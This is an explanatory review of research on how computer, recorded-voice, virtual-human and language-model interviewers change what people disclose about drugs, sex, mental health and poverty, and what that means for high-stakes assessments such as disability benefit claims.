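# How machine interviewers change what people disclose in high-stakes assessments

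## Machine interviewers and the reasons people withhold information

A machine interviewer is any system that asks a person questions and records the answers without a human interviewer. The simplest play recorded questions over the telephone, and the newest are AI agents that converse and compose their own follow-up questions. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, reviewed 39 experiments published since 1969 and found that people on average disclosed more to a computer than to a human interviewer or on a paper form. Most such research takes place in surveys and laboratories, where the answers don't affect the person giving them. The effect of a machine interviewer is much less clear in benefit agencies, clinics and courts, where the answers have consequences.

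In a hypothetical case, a woman applying for a disability benefit has suicidal thoughts, drinks heavily, and does a few hours of undeclared cash work a week. She is also unsure when her symptoms began or when she left her last job. When an interviewer asks about these things, she may give a wrong or incomplete answer to every question, each time for a different reason.

She hides her suicidal thoughts because telling a stranger about them is mortifying, even though disclosing them would probably help her claim and bring her more money. She hides her drinking more out of worry than shame, since she doesn't know who reads the file and her answer might reach her doctor or a family court. She falsely denies the cash work to keep receiving the full payment. She has no motive for withholding the dates, which she just doesn't remember.

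*The Science of Asking Questions*, by Schaeffer and Presser (2003), describes a sequence common to most models of answering, in which a person understands the question, retrieves or constructs an answer, and reports it. The claimant gets her dates wrong at retrieval, but she has the true answers about her drinking, cash work and suicidal thoughts in mind and withholds or changes them when reporting. Fearing a consequence and gaining from a lie overlap, since avoiding a loss is a kind of gain, and people have mixed motives. The distinction is still useful because a machine could plausibly remove embarrassment but does not by itself change the consequences of a truthful answer.

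### Social desirability bias

Survey researchers call part of this problem social desirability bias, the tendency to make oneself look good by underreporting what others would disapprove of and overreporting what they would admire. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, includes "social fraud" among the taboo topics where this bias distorts survey estimates. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, concludes that misreporting depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties.

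In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) think the usual term, "social desirability bias", is too loose because it doesn't specify who desires the answer or why the respondent should care, and it leaves out fines, prison and violence. They prefer "sensitivity bias", which they argue occurs only under four conditions. The respondent has in mind a "social referent", who can be a person, an organisation or even the respondent herself. She thinks the referent could learn or infer her answer. She believes the referent prefers a particular answer. She also expects social, monetary or physical harm if she gives a different one. If any of these conditions is missing, a direct question should be free of this bias, though the respondent may still misremember.

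These conditions are useful for thinking about machines because the claimant has at least two audiences, the interviewer and the agency. Replacing the human interviewer with a machine removes the first, but the agency still reads the file and controls the money. On this account, a machine should make her more willing to disclose her suicidal thoughts, somewhat more willing to disclose her drinking if she misjudges who will see the answer, and hardly more willing to disclose her cash work.

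The bias may also be smaller than commonly believed. Blair and colleagues compared answers to direct questions with results from thirty years of list experiments, in which people report how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones. The results typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and on some subjects the difference was close to zero.

### Disclosure, accuracy and oversharing

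Disclosure means telling an interviewer something personal, whether or not it is accurate. Accuracy is how closely what a person reports matches the truth. Oversharing is disclosing more than the question needs, or more than the person would want to on reflection. Any of these can rise while the others stay the same or fall.

Suppose the claimant truthfully tells a human interviewer that she thinks about suicide roughly once a week. Alone with a chatbot and thinking about her payments, she instead describes nightly thoughts and a plan she never made, so she discloses more but less accurately. If the machine lets her pause to find an old payslip, and she corrects the month she left work from March to June, her accuracy improves without her revealing anything more personal. If it asks how she sleeps and she types three paragraphs about her brother's drug conviction, she is oversharing, even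 though every word is true.

The cash work is harder to judge. The agency needs that fact to settle its question, so by the standard of need she hasn't overshared if she admits it. Her answer would be honest, but she may regret it the next morning, and her lawyer would be right to call it a mistake.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) defines oversharing slightly differently, to include anything beyond what people "would naturally share without using a chatbot". Taken literally, this makes every increase in disclosure to a chatbot a harm. If the claimant had hidden her suicidal thoughts from human doctors for years and then told a machine, she would have overshared, even if telling it got her treatment she wanted. Her own judgement on reflection is the better test, although it is harder to measure.

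### From recorded questions to language models

Recorded telephone interviews, which the industry calls interactive voice response, play a message and wait for the person to press a key. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that a designer must write every branch and record every follow-up in advance, and that callers usually can't ask what a question means, correct an earlier answer or hear part of a question again. If a system like this asked the claimant whether she drinks more than fourteen units a week, it couldn't detect that she doesn't know what a unit is.

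Audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) moved the recording to a laptop. The respondent hears the questions on headphones and enters the answers herself. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001) point out in *Social Presence in Web Surveys* that most such interviews happen in the respondent's home with an interviewer present, and sometimes with family around. ACASI still hides her answers from them, so the claimant could report drinking a bottle of vodka a day without the interviewer across the table knowing. The program can guide her through a complicated questionnaire, but it doesn't react to her.

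Virtual humans are animated figures on a screen that speak, listen and respond as an interviewer would. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues used one called SimSensei for mental-health screening in *It's Only a Computer*. It opens with small talk about where the person comes from, moves on to symptoms, and closes with cheerful questions such as what the person is proudest of. During the interview it nods, says it is sorry to hear something, and asks for more. Its lines come from a fixed library that the developers built from face-to-face interviews. Human operators first controlled the figure from another room, deciding when it should speak, probe, sympathise or nod, and the developers trained the automatic version on those decisions.

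Giving a machine interviewer a face has mixed effects. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* compared more and less animated interviewers. People smiled at and acknowledged the livelier ones more, but reported feeling less comfortable with them.

Language-model interviewers generate what they say instead of drawing on a fixed library. Tirumala and colleagues, three of the four of whom work for a vendor, VKL Research, review voice systems in which one program transcribes the speech, a large language model generates the response, and another program speaks it. Such a system has run a 123-question survey lasting about half an hour. It can explain a question and detect that "liberal" doesn't settle the choice between "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal". Transcription errors affect around 5% of words under good conditions but average nearly 11% in live conversation.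 Because the model receives only text, without the tone of voice, it can't distinguish a flat "I'm fine" from a tearful one.

In the text interviewer that Li and colleagues built, three modules produce the follow-ups. The first writes the next message and is instructed to "elicit a concrete personal story". The second checks the conversation against a list of required topics and determines whether the interview can move on or the person must say more. The third checks that the message stays on topic and contains exactly one question. People could skip questions, but the design pushes for detail by default, unlike a keypad menu or ACASI.

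Machine interviewers also vary in memory. A language-model interviewer can use what the claimant said twenty minutes earlier, so it could detect that her dates conflict. But *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026) warns that the system it describes, which runs on a small model, may lose track of an interview that lasts several hours.

This last kind of machine differs from the others most in its ability to judge people. A recorded menu can only check which key someone pressed. The module that determines whether a person has said enough already assesses her, at least for completeness, and an agency could add another that rates her credibility. Much of the older evidence is about machines that people had good reason to think weren't evaluating them.

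### Why a machine might change the answers

One explanation is that people fear judgement less when a machine interviews them. Gratch and colleagues distinguish the "mere presence" of another person in the room from the "mere belief" that someone is evaluating the answers as they are given. They cite an older survey technique in which the interviewer asks questions aloud and respondents seal their written answers in an envelope. People answer more honestly when nobody reacts immediately, even if someone will read the answers later. If belief is what matters, people should answer a virtual human more frankly when they think software controls it than when they think a person does, regardless of which actually does.

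In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents to follow-up surveys said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI interviewer as with a human. These comfort ratings don't show what respondents told the AI or whether it was true.

A sense of anonymity is a separate explanation from the fear of judgement, although writers often confuse the two. It is the belief that no one can later connect an answer to the person who gave it. Gratch and colleagues assured all their participants that the system preserved their anonymity, including those told that a colleague was watching from the next room. Weisband and Kiesler discuss an "illusion of privacy", in which answers seem to vanish into the computer and people get careless. If inexperience produces that illusion, the extra disclosure should shrink as the public gets used to computers, and students should show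 less of it than other adults. In their data the effect shrank over the years, but it was no smaller among students.

According to the social-presence explanation, people disclose more to a computer because a plain screen lacks the cues that remind them they are in company, such as a face, a gaze or a raised eyebrow. Weisband and Kiesler reasoned that, if missing social cues are the cause, computers should have a bigger advantage over face-to-face interviews than over paper forms, and a bigger one on sensitive questions than on routine ones.

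The opposing view is that people treat computers socially even when they don't mean to. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people mindlessly applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers. If people also do this in interviews, they will manage impressions in front of a machine too. Tourangeau and colleagues applied this idea to a web survey, predicting that adding an investigator's photograph and chatty personal feedback would reduce admissions of drug use and drinking and increase claims of voting and churchgoing.

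Rapport complicates things further. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, argue that people also disclose more to an interviewer with whom they feel a connection, and that a virtual human can offer this without giving up anonymity. On that argument a friendly face should help. The explanations therefore part ways when a designer changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Add a talking face | Say an unseen human is watching | Attach a name to the record |
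|---|---|---|---|
| Less fear of being judged | Little change | Less disclosure | Little change |
| Sense of anonymity | Little change | Less disclosure | Less disclosure |
| Less social presence | Less disclosure | Little change | Little change |
| People treat computers socially | Less disclosure | Little change | No clear prediction |
| Rapport | More disclosure | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

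More than one of these explanations can be true. Laboratory experiments with virtual humans give some support to both the fear-of-judgement and social-presence accounts, but the web survey by Tourangeau and colleagues, with 3,047 respondents, found little support for the social-presence account. None of the explanations accounts for the claimant's uncertain dates. Only anonymity applies directly to her cash work, and an agency that pays her by name can't honestly offer it.

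### When the answers have consequences

An assessment is high-stakes when a person's answers help determine a benefit, a treatment, a job, a legal status or a liability. Answers to an anonymous research survey have no such consequences for the person, so the survey may be a poor guide to what people will do in a high-stakes assessment.

US soldiers returning from deployment answer questions about trauma symptoms on an official form that enters their health records. Lucas and colleagues note that soldiers may see a positive result as a threat to future postings and security clearances. In a study of one brigade, soldiers were two to four times as likely to report problems when they answered anonymously. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, who co-wrote the study, told Fox News in *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops* that soldiers worried about their careers and how others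 would see them. The same report describes the official form as computer-based, so soldiers were withholding information even though they were already answering a machine.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the study compared soldiers who agreed to an anonymous survey with the larger group that took the official one, and the two groups weren't identical. Lucas and colleagues gave both versions to the same 24 National Guard members and found no significant difference, though with so few people they could easily have missed one.

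*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) came closer to isolating the effect of asking for a name. The researchers gave questionnaires to 611 British personnel in Iraq, and every second form asked for a name, service number and address. They promised everyone that commanders would not see individual answers. On the anonymous forms, 4.8% of respondents (15 people) had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% (5 people) on the named forms. Rates of common mental disorders did not differ significantly. Those with anonymous forms were also more likely to agree that seeking help would make them look weak (47% against 34%), but equally likely to say it would harm their careers. That looks more like embarrassment than fear of consequences, which fits the promise that commanders would not see individual answers.

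A survey also needs only the group's total to be accurate, while an assessment needs each person's answer to be accurate. Suppose 30 of 100 claimants drink heavily, but 10 of them deny it and 10 moderate drinkers say they drink heavily. The survey correctly reports 30%, but an agency deciding case by case has the wrong information about 20 people.

Incentives also affect what higher disclosure means. Fear and colleagues took their higher anonymous figures to be nearer the truth because anonymous respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate. That inference is reasonable for a research survey, but not for a disability claimant, whose payments may depend on how ill she is. If she reports more symptoms to a machine than to a human, the extra symptoms may be real ones she was too ashamed to mention to a person or invented ones she hopes will increase her payments, and a count of disclosures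 won't distinguish between them.

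## Survey experiments comparing computers with human interviewers

The best evidence that people tell machines more comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign each person to a computer or a human interviewer, ask everyone the same questions, and compare the answers. The computers simply display text or play recordings, and most of the questions are about sex and drugs.

### An ACASI session, step by step

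*Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) tested ACASI on a general sample of adults when laptops were still a novelty. An interviewer brought a laptop to the respondent's home, entered an identification number, explained the keys, and handed it over with earphones. The first few questions were for practice, starting with the respondent's date of birth. This took more keystrokes than any other answer, so a person who could enter it could probably manage the rest.

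From then on, each question appeared by itself on the screen while a recorded voice read it aloud. When the respondent keyed in an answer, the recording stopped if it was still playing, and the next question appeared. She could go back to an earlier question or refuse one, but she couldn't move forward without entering something. The interviewer stayed in the room throughout. Tourangeau and Smith told their interviewers not to look at the screen, to keep busy with paperwork, and to listen for beeps that might mean the respondent was stuck.

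Other respondents used the same program without sound, or had an interviewer who read the questions off the screen and typed in the replies. All three versions used the same wording. If people admit more on the silent computer than to the interviewer, the difference should come from who reads the questions and enters the answers. Any further increase with ACASI should come from the recorded voice.

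This reasoning only works if people are randomly assigned to each version. *Evaluating audio computer assisted self-interviews in urban south African communities* (Beauclair, Meng and colleagues, 2013) reports on 878 people in Cape Town, all questioned by ACASI. Men were 3.4 times as likely as women to report more than two partners in the past year. This gap was much smaller than in face-to-face surveys from Lesotho, Swaziland and Zimbabwe, and the researchers took this as a sign that ACASI reduces social desirability bias. But the gap may also be smaller because men and women in Cape Town behave more alike than those in the other three countries.

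Random assignment removes this doubt. On average it puts the same share of marijuana smokers in each group, so if many more people in one group admit to smoking it, the interview method is the likely cause. Survey researchers call this a mode effect. It is still unclear which feature of the interviewer causes it, because a computer removes the human listener but also changes the voice, the pace and how awkward it is to refuse to answer.

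### The Cook County results

Tourangeau and Smith sampled homes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and assigned each home to one of three versions of the survey before any interviewer visited. Of 643 eligible adults aged 18 to 45, 365 took part (57%), and the rate was similar across versions. Because of a software fault, 79 of the interviews could not be retrieved from the laptops. The researchers redid 53 of them, which left 339 to analyse.

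| Behaviour reported | Human interviewer | Silent computer | ACASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana, ever | 44.8% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| Marijuana, past year | 16.2% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| Cocaine, ever | 11.3% | 11.4% | 20.4% |
| Cocaine, past month | 1.9% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Oral sex, past five years | 51.5% | 64.6% | 75.3% |
| Anal sex, past five years | 4.8% | 9.8% | 20.2% |

ACASI has the highest figure in every row. The differences for both sexual behaviours are unlikely to be due to chance, but among the drug questions that is true only of ever having used marijuana. Three people in the ACASI group and two in the interviewer group reported using cocaine in the past month.

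The silent computer's figures for past-year marijuana use and for cocaine use are almost identical to the interviewer's. That is hard to explain if people admit more drug use because no interviewer hears the answer. The result could be due to chance, since the two computer versions didn't differ significantly on any drug question. Some respondents may also have understood the questions better when they heard them.

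Staffing may also explain some of ACASI's lead. Only eight interviewers had laptops fast enough to play the sound, and in the main round of fieldwork they did only ACASI interviews while their colleagues handled the other two versions. ACASI respondents were also better educated, but adjusting for education didn't change the conclusions.

The questions about sexual partners allow a rough check on honesty, because men and women in a closed population must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners. Men consistently report more, however. In Cook County, men averaged 8.4 lifetime partners and women 4.8. Tourangeau and Smith expected men to overstate their numbers to an interviewer and women to understate theirs. The results tended to fit that expectation. Women using ACASI reported 1.64 times as many partners in the past year as women talking to an interviewer, while men using ACASI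 reported a quarter fewer than men talking to one.

This pattern wasn't statistically significant by itself, but it became significant for past-year and lifetime partners when the researchers took account of which opinion statements people had just rated. The mode made a large difference among respondents who had rated restrictive statements, such as that casual sex is unwise and often dangerous, but little difference among those who had rated permissive ones. That makes sense if the restrictive statements reminded people of what others might think of them.

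Men reported less to the computer than to the interviewer. If they were boasting to the interviewer, the computer made their answers more honest, so more disclosure should not be assumed to be better disclosure.

The answer options had a bigger effect on these counts than the computer did. People whose options ran from 0 to "5 or more" reported 1.4 partners on average in the past year, while people whose options ran up to "100 or more" reported 3.4. The averages for the three modes ranged from 1.9 to 2.3, a difference that chance could easily produce.

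### Teenage boys and telephone surveys

In a 1998 *Science* paper, Turner, Ku and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,690 respondents in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males. They randomly assigned the boys and young men to audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) or a paper questionnaire. The estimated rates of sex with other males, injecting drugs, and sex with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high with ACASI as with paper. Both groups filled in their own answers, so the experiment compares a computer with paper and doesn't measure the effect of removing an interviewer.

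According to the Media Awareness Project's news story *Sex And Drugs And Teenage Boys*, about 5% of the boys who answered by computer said they had injected street drugs, four times the share among those who answered on paper. On less taboo subjects, the two methods gave similar results, with about 65% reporting that they had drunk alcohol and 50% that they had had sex with a female.

Bigger increases for more shameful acts could mean that the computer made the boys more honest, but careless or joking answers would produce much the same pattern. Suppose 1% of boys have injected drugs, and 4% of all boys give the wrong answer by mistake or as a joke. The reported rate rises to about 5%, and about four in five of those admissions are false. The same 4% error rate would lower a true drinking rate of 65% only to about 64%, because false admissions would offset about half of the false denials.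 Distinguishing honesty from error requires an independent check, such as a laboratory test.

Respondents do seem to make mistakes on this scale. Van der Elst, Okuku and colleagues (2009), in *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, had 139 women and 259 men near Mombasa, Kenya, answer the same questions both face to face and by ACASI. Many of the participants were sex workers. When asked whether they had ever paid for sex, 5.8% of the women said yes to an interviewer and 49.3% said yes to the computer. It seems more plausible that many women misunderstood the question as asking whether someone had paid them than that half of them had been hiding that they had paid for sex. An interviewer would probably have noticed the misunderstanding.

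In *Improving epidemiological surveys of sexual behaviour conducted by telephone* (2009), Turner, Al-Tayyib and colleagues randomly assigned people in a national US sample of 1,543 and a Baltimore sample of 744 to answer questions from either a human caller or a computer running a telephone version of ACASI. They reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people admit something to a human caller, the odds are 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio of 2 doubles that to 0.105. Odds are converted back to a percentage by dividing them by one plus the odds, so 0.105 divided by 1.105 gives about 9.5%. An odds ratio of 2 therefore nearly doubles the number of admissions for behaviour that few people admit. If 50% of people admit the behaviour to a human caller, the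 same odds ratio raises the figure only to 67%.

The odds of reporting recent anal sex were twice as high with a computer as with a human interviewer (odds ratio 2.00). The odds ratios were lower for several less stigmatised subjects: 1.49 for sex during menstruation, 1.45 for the respondent's own sexual difficulties, 1.40 for giving oral sex and 1.36 for receiving it.

People were less likely to tell the machine than a human interviewer that they had a main sexual partner (odds ratio 0.56). If 80% of people report a main partner to a human, that ratio implies that 69% would report one to the machine. Having a steady partner is respectable, so some people may have invented one for the human caller. Or people may have denied having a partner to avoid further questions about that partner.

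Both men and women were more likely to tell the machine than a human interviewer that they had first had sex before a given age, for cutoffs from 12 to 15. Men were also more likely to tell the machine that they hadn't had sex by a given age, for cutoffs from 20 to 24. Either answer might embarrass a man, and a general tendency to claim more sexual experience wouldn't explain the second result.

### Smaller effects in southern Africa

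Some of the effects in *Asking Sensitive Questions* are very large, but later trials elsewhere have often found smaller ones. Harling, Gumede and colleagues ran a trial in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, in 2015, described in *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*. They randomly assigned 504 adults to an interviewer with a paper form, an interviewer with a tablet, a self-interview on a silent tablet, or a self-interview with audio (ACASI), and interviewed 340 of them.

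On the seven most sensitive yes-or-no questions, which covered topics such as forced sex and exchanging sex for gifts, an average of 6.1% of respondents said yes when they entered their own answers, compared with 4.2% when an interviewer entered them. This is a relative increase of 45% but only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.6). Across all 15 yes-or-no questions about sexual behaviour, the researchers found no significant difference between the two methods.

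Self-interviewing had drawbacks too. The median interview took 8 minutes with an interviewer using a tablet, 14 on the silent tablet and 20 with ACASI. People also declined more questions when they answered for themselves, 6.5% on average compared with 4.4%. The design probably accounts for some of that difference, because people using the tablet could see the "Prefer not to answer" option on every question, while interviewers had the option but didn't explicitly offer it. When a machine makes refusing easy, people may therefore answer fewer questions but answer some of them more honestly.

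Of the 166 people assigned to complete the survey themselves, 29 ended up with an interviewer instead, mostly because they couldn't read or had poor eyesight. Only five of them came from the ACASI group. Harling and colleagues kept all 29 in their original groups for the main analysis. Moving them would have undone the randomisation, because the people left in the self-interview groups would have been younger and better able to read.

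The researchers suggest that the effect may have been small because some participants knew that naming more partners brought more questions. The local health institute had been asking residents about their sexual health every year for over a decade. People who have learned to keep an interview short may give the same answers to a person and a computer. The trial couldn't confirm this, but people who have renewed a benefit claim several times have also had the chance to learn which answers bring more questions.

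An earlier trial in rural Zimbabwe produced larger effects. In *How you ask really matters*, Langhaug, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 1,495 young people to one of four methods: a paper questionnaire, the same questionnaire with a soundtrack on headphones, ACASI, or an interviewer with a ballot box. The ballot-box interviewer read out the questions, but respondents marked their sensitive answers privately and put them in a locked box.

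The odds of reporting ever having had sex were twice as high with either ACASI or paper and headphones as with plain paper, so the computer itself may have added little on this question. Participants said hearing the questions while reading them helped their understanding, and the headphones made some feel they were in a world of their own. The ballot box did no better than plain paper, even though respondents understood the interviewer couldn't see their answers. Some were uncomfortable hearing another person say sexual words aloud.

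ACASI did have the advantage of directing people to the right questions, which a soundtrack can't easily do. On paper, 14% of respondents made mistakes following the instructions after the question about whether they had had sex, compared with none of those using ACASI. A machine can therefore produce a fuller record simply because fewer people make mistakes getting through the form.

### Reporting hunger and poverty

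The same Zimbabwean trial also included questions about poverty, which are closer to what a benefit agency needs to know. In *‘How Poor Are You?’*, Pascoe, Hargreaves and colleagues (2013) found that 10% of young people told an interviewer that an adult in their household had skipped a meal in the past week, compared with 22% who reported this using ACASI and 26% on paper. For going a whole day without food, the figures were 10%, 20% and 23%, in the same order.

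Some participants answered twice, a week apart, so the researchers could compare each person's answers. Among those who spoke to an interviewer first, 11% reported a day without food, rising to 22% when they filled in the answers themselves. Among those who filled in the answers themselves first, 22% reported it, falling to 6% with an interviewer. As expected, reports were more common without an interviewer in both groups, so growing familiarity with the questions can't explain the difference. Only 131 people switched methods, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

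The method made little difference to how often people reported some signs of poverty. About 56% said they had missed school for lack of fees, with or without an interviewer, and reports of owning a bicycle or an oxcart barely changed. These facts may be less embarrassing than having no food at home, or better known to the neighbours.

Shame is a better explanation of the gap than the hope of aid. Some families may have exaggerated their hunger in that hope, but they would have had just as much reason to exaggerate to an interviewer. If shame does explain the gap, some people who badly need help may understate their need to an official, and a machine or a paper form could get them closer to what they are owed. A benefit interview also gives people a financial reason to exaggerate, and the trial offers no evidence on how they would weigh the money against the shame.

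### The interviewer in the room

Interviewers sometimes help respondents during ACASI, even though it is meant to keep answers private from them. West and Peytcheva (2014), in *Can Interviewer Behaviors During ACASI Affect Data Quality?*, analysed 22,682 interviews from the US National Survey of Family Growth, conducted by 108 interviewers between 2006 and 2010. After each interview, the interviewer recorded where she had sat, whether she could see the screen, and whether she had helped. Some interviewers helped in fewer than 5% of their interviews and others in about half.

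Among respondents the interviewer had helped, 16% reported using marijuana at least twice in the past year, compared with 21% of those she hadn't helped. There was a gap of about the same size between respondents whose screens she could see and those whose screens she couldn't. Merely sitting next to the respondent made no clear difference.

Interviewers were not randomly assigned to help or stay away, so these differences are weaker evidence than the experiments. People who need help with a laptop may simply smoke less marijuana. After West and Peytcheva adjusted for age, sex, education and ethnicity, help was still associated with fewer reports of marijuana use, but the interviewer's ability to see the screen was not.

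Unexpectedly, women were more likely to report that their first intercourse was not consensual when the interviewer could see the screen (14%) than when she couldn't (8%). West and Peytcheva suggest that some women may have wanted the interviewer's sympathy, or wanted to stay consistent with what they had already told her aloud. The evidence for this difference was weak after adjustment, but it suggests that an interviewer who can see the answers doesn't always discourage people from disclosing painful things.

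Interviewers also sometimes take over computer self-interviews. West and Peytcheva cite 1996 work by Couper and Rowe in which interviewers completed 14% of the intended self-interviews themselves and read the questions aloud in another 7%. Recording that a person "answered by computer" can therefore hide a lot of human involvement. If a caseworker sits beside a benefit claimant to help with a chatbot, the claimant may have no more privacy than in an ordinary interview.

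### Computers compared with paper

Early experiments often changed two things at once. Tourangeau and Smith cite a 1984 survey by Waterton and Duffy in which people reported about 35% more drinking to a computer than to an interviewer. The computer replaced the interviewer's paper form and also let people enter their own answers, so either change could have caused the difference.

A researcher needs four groups to separate the effect of using a computer from the effect of answering without an interviewer: an interviewer with paper, an interviewer with a computer, a person alone with paper, and a person alone with a computer. Tourangeau and Smith describe a study by Jobe and colleagues that did this with 1,000 women in Chicago. Entering their own answers, whether on a computer or on paper, clearly changed what the women reported, particularly about sexual behaviour, while using a computer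 instead of paper made little difference.

Computers can even elicit less disclosure than paper in a room that isn't private, where people sitting nearby can easily read the screen. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, answered questions about drugs, sex, crime and abuse. Those using paper reported most of these more often than those using computers, and the computer users who sat very close to other students reported the least.

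Paper questionnaires can also expose people's answers. In *Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms*, Simms, Kanengoni and colleagues (2026) studied 1,240 Zimbabwean health workers attending a health check, randomly assigning each working day to ACASI or paper. People using paper handed their form to a research assistant, who saw each answer while scoring it immediately. ACASI left only a summary on the screen, showing whether the person had passed certain thresholds. The rate of probable common mental disorder was 19.4% with ACASI and 14.1% on paper, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Reports of partner violence rose more sharply with ACASI, while reports of anxiety didn't differ. Much of ACASI's advantage here could come from hiding the individual answers, which sealing the paper forms in envelopes might also have done.

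In the same paper, Simms and colleagues cite a study in India where women reported less domestic violence by ACASI than face to face. Only 7% of those women had ever used a computer. Unfamiliar equipment can make people hesitate, and if they have to ask someone nearby for help, they lose the privacy the computer was meant to provide.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. The main meta-analyses on this subject compare different things, so their results appear to contradict each other.

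Weisband and Kiesler combined 100 measures of disclosure from studies comparing computers with interviewers or paper. On average, people disclosed more to computers, and the difference was larger when the comparison was with face-to-face interviewers, when the questions were sensitive, and when the respondents were medical or psychiatric patients. The difference was smaller in later studies, which Weisband and Kiesler attribute partly to changes in computer interfaces. An average across both comparisons isn't a good estimate of either, because it depends on how many studies of each kind there were.

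*A Meta-Analytic Study of Social Desirability Distortion* (Richman, Kiesler and colleagues, 1999) drew on 61 studies and found, on average, almost no difference in distortion between computer and paper questionnaires, but less distortion on a computer than in a face-to-face interview. Computer questionnaires produced less distortion than paper ones when people were alone and could go back to change their answers.

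In *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (2014), Dodou and de Winter also found no difference between computers and paper. They mainly combined scores on questionnaires designed to detect people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous, for example by claiming that they never gossip. But someone who is equally likely to deny gossiping on paper and on a screen might still be more willing to admit using heroin on the screen.

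In *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, Gnambs and Kaspar (2015) combined 460 results from experiments with a total of 125,672 participants and found that people reported more undesirable behaviour on computers than on paper. The difference was largest for the most sensitive behaviour and when people answered individually instead of in groups. They found no added benefit from sound, which fits poorly with the Zimbabwean results, although young people in a place where sexual terms rarely appear in print may benefit more from a recording.

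The meta-analyses and the four-group experiment in Chicago together suggest that removing the interviewer matters more than adding a computer. People probably disclose somewhat more on a computer than on paper when the subject is very sensitive and they are alone. For an agency, this means that a chatbot should have to do better than a plain form filled in privately, as well as better than a caseworker.

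### Answers with nothing at stake

Researchers generally promise survey respondents confidentiality, so a person in Cook County who reported smoking marijuana on a laptop risked little more than embarrassment, and using the laptop removed most of that embarrassment. These conditions are close to ideal for a machine interviewer. None of these experiments varied whether an agency with power over the respondent would see the answers, so they can't show how much of the extra disclosure would remain in a benefit interview.

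The Mombasa study comes closest to a high-stakes interview, because the participants were joining an HIV trial that recruited people on the basis of their sexual behaviour. Men reported more group sex, drug injection and rape by computer than they had face to face. But van der Elst and colleagues found fewer reports by computer of the behaviours that recruiters were looking for, namely sex work, anal sex and sex between men. Some participants may have falsely reported these behaviours to the interviewer to secure a place in the trial, though misread questions could also explain the difference.

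## Checks of survey answers against records and laboratory tests

Most experiments on machine interviewers compare two sets of answers without any way of knowing which is right. Researchers usually assume that the higher reported rate of embarrassing behaviour is more accurate, because people have more reason to hide such behaviour than to invent it. This assumption is reasonable, but mistakes and jokes can also raise the rate, as they may have done among the teenage boys who reported injecting drugs. Validation studies test the assumption by comparing answers with records, laboratory tests or another independent measure.

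### How errors can pass for honesty

The rate a survey records depends on prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Prevalence is the share of people who have done the thing in question. Sensitivity is the share of those people who say yes when asked. Specificity is the share of everyone else who say no.

Reported rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The part before the plus sign gives the true admissions, and the part after it gives the false ones.

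Suppose that 10% of people have used cocaine in the past year. With a human interviewer, half of the users admit it and nobody else says yes, so the recorded rate is 5%. With machine A, 70% of users admit it, but 2% of non-users say yes by mistake. True admissions make up 7% of the sample and false ones 1.8%, so the recorded rate is 8.8%. With machine B, half of the users admit it, as with the human, but 4% of non-users say yes by mistake, so the recorded rate is 5% plus 3.6%, or 8.6%.

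| Per 1,000 people | Human interviewer | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who admit it | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Users who deny it | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Non-users recorded as users | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Recorded rate | 5.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| People with a wrong answer on record | 50 | 48 | 86 |

An ordinary mode experiment measures only the recorded rates, so the two machines would look almost equally good, even though people are no more candid with machine B than with the human interviewer.

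Machine A makes people more candid, but that helps a survey more than an assessment. Its estimate for the whole group is much closer to the true rate of 10% than the human interviewer's, yet it still records the wrong answer for 48 people, compared with the interviewer's 50.

### University records

In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) provide some of the best evidence that machines can get more accurate answers. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a human telephone interviewer, a recorded telephone interview or a web questionnaire. They asked about flattering and unflattering parts of the graduates' academic careers and compared the answers with the university's records. Graduates reported more sensitive information on the web than to the human interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. The recorded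 interview fell in between.

Records like these can expose both false admissions and false denials, because universities record good marks as well as bad ones. They also allowed the researchers to examine whether each method attracted different kinds of people, an effect that most mode experiments can't separate from differences in honesty.

Kreuter and colleagues also found that graduates' actual records influenced whether they considered a question sensitive. Someone with top marks has little reason to mind a question about failing a course. A machine may therefore mostly benefit the few people with something to hide, in which case an average over all respondents would understate the benefit to them. However, a bad mark is a fairly mild secret, and graduates are used to filling in forms.

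### Tests for semen and infections

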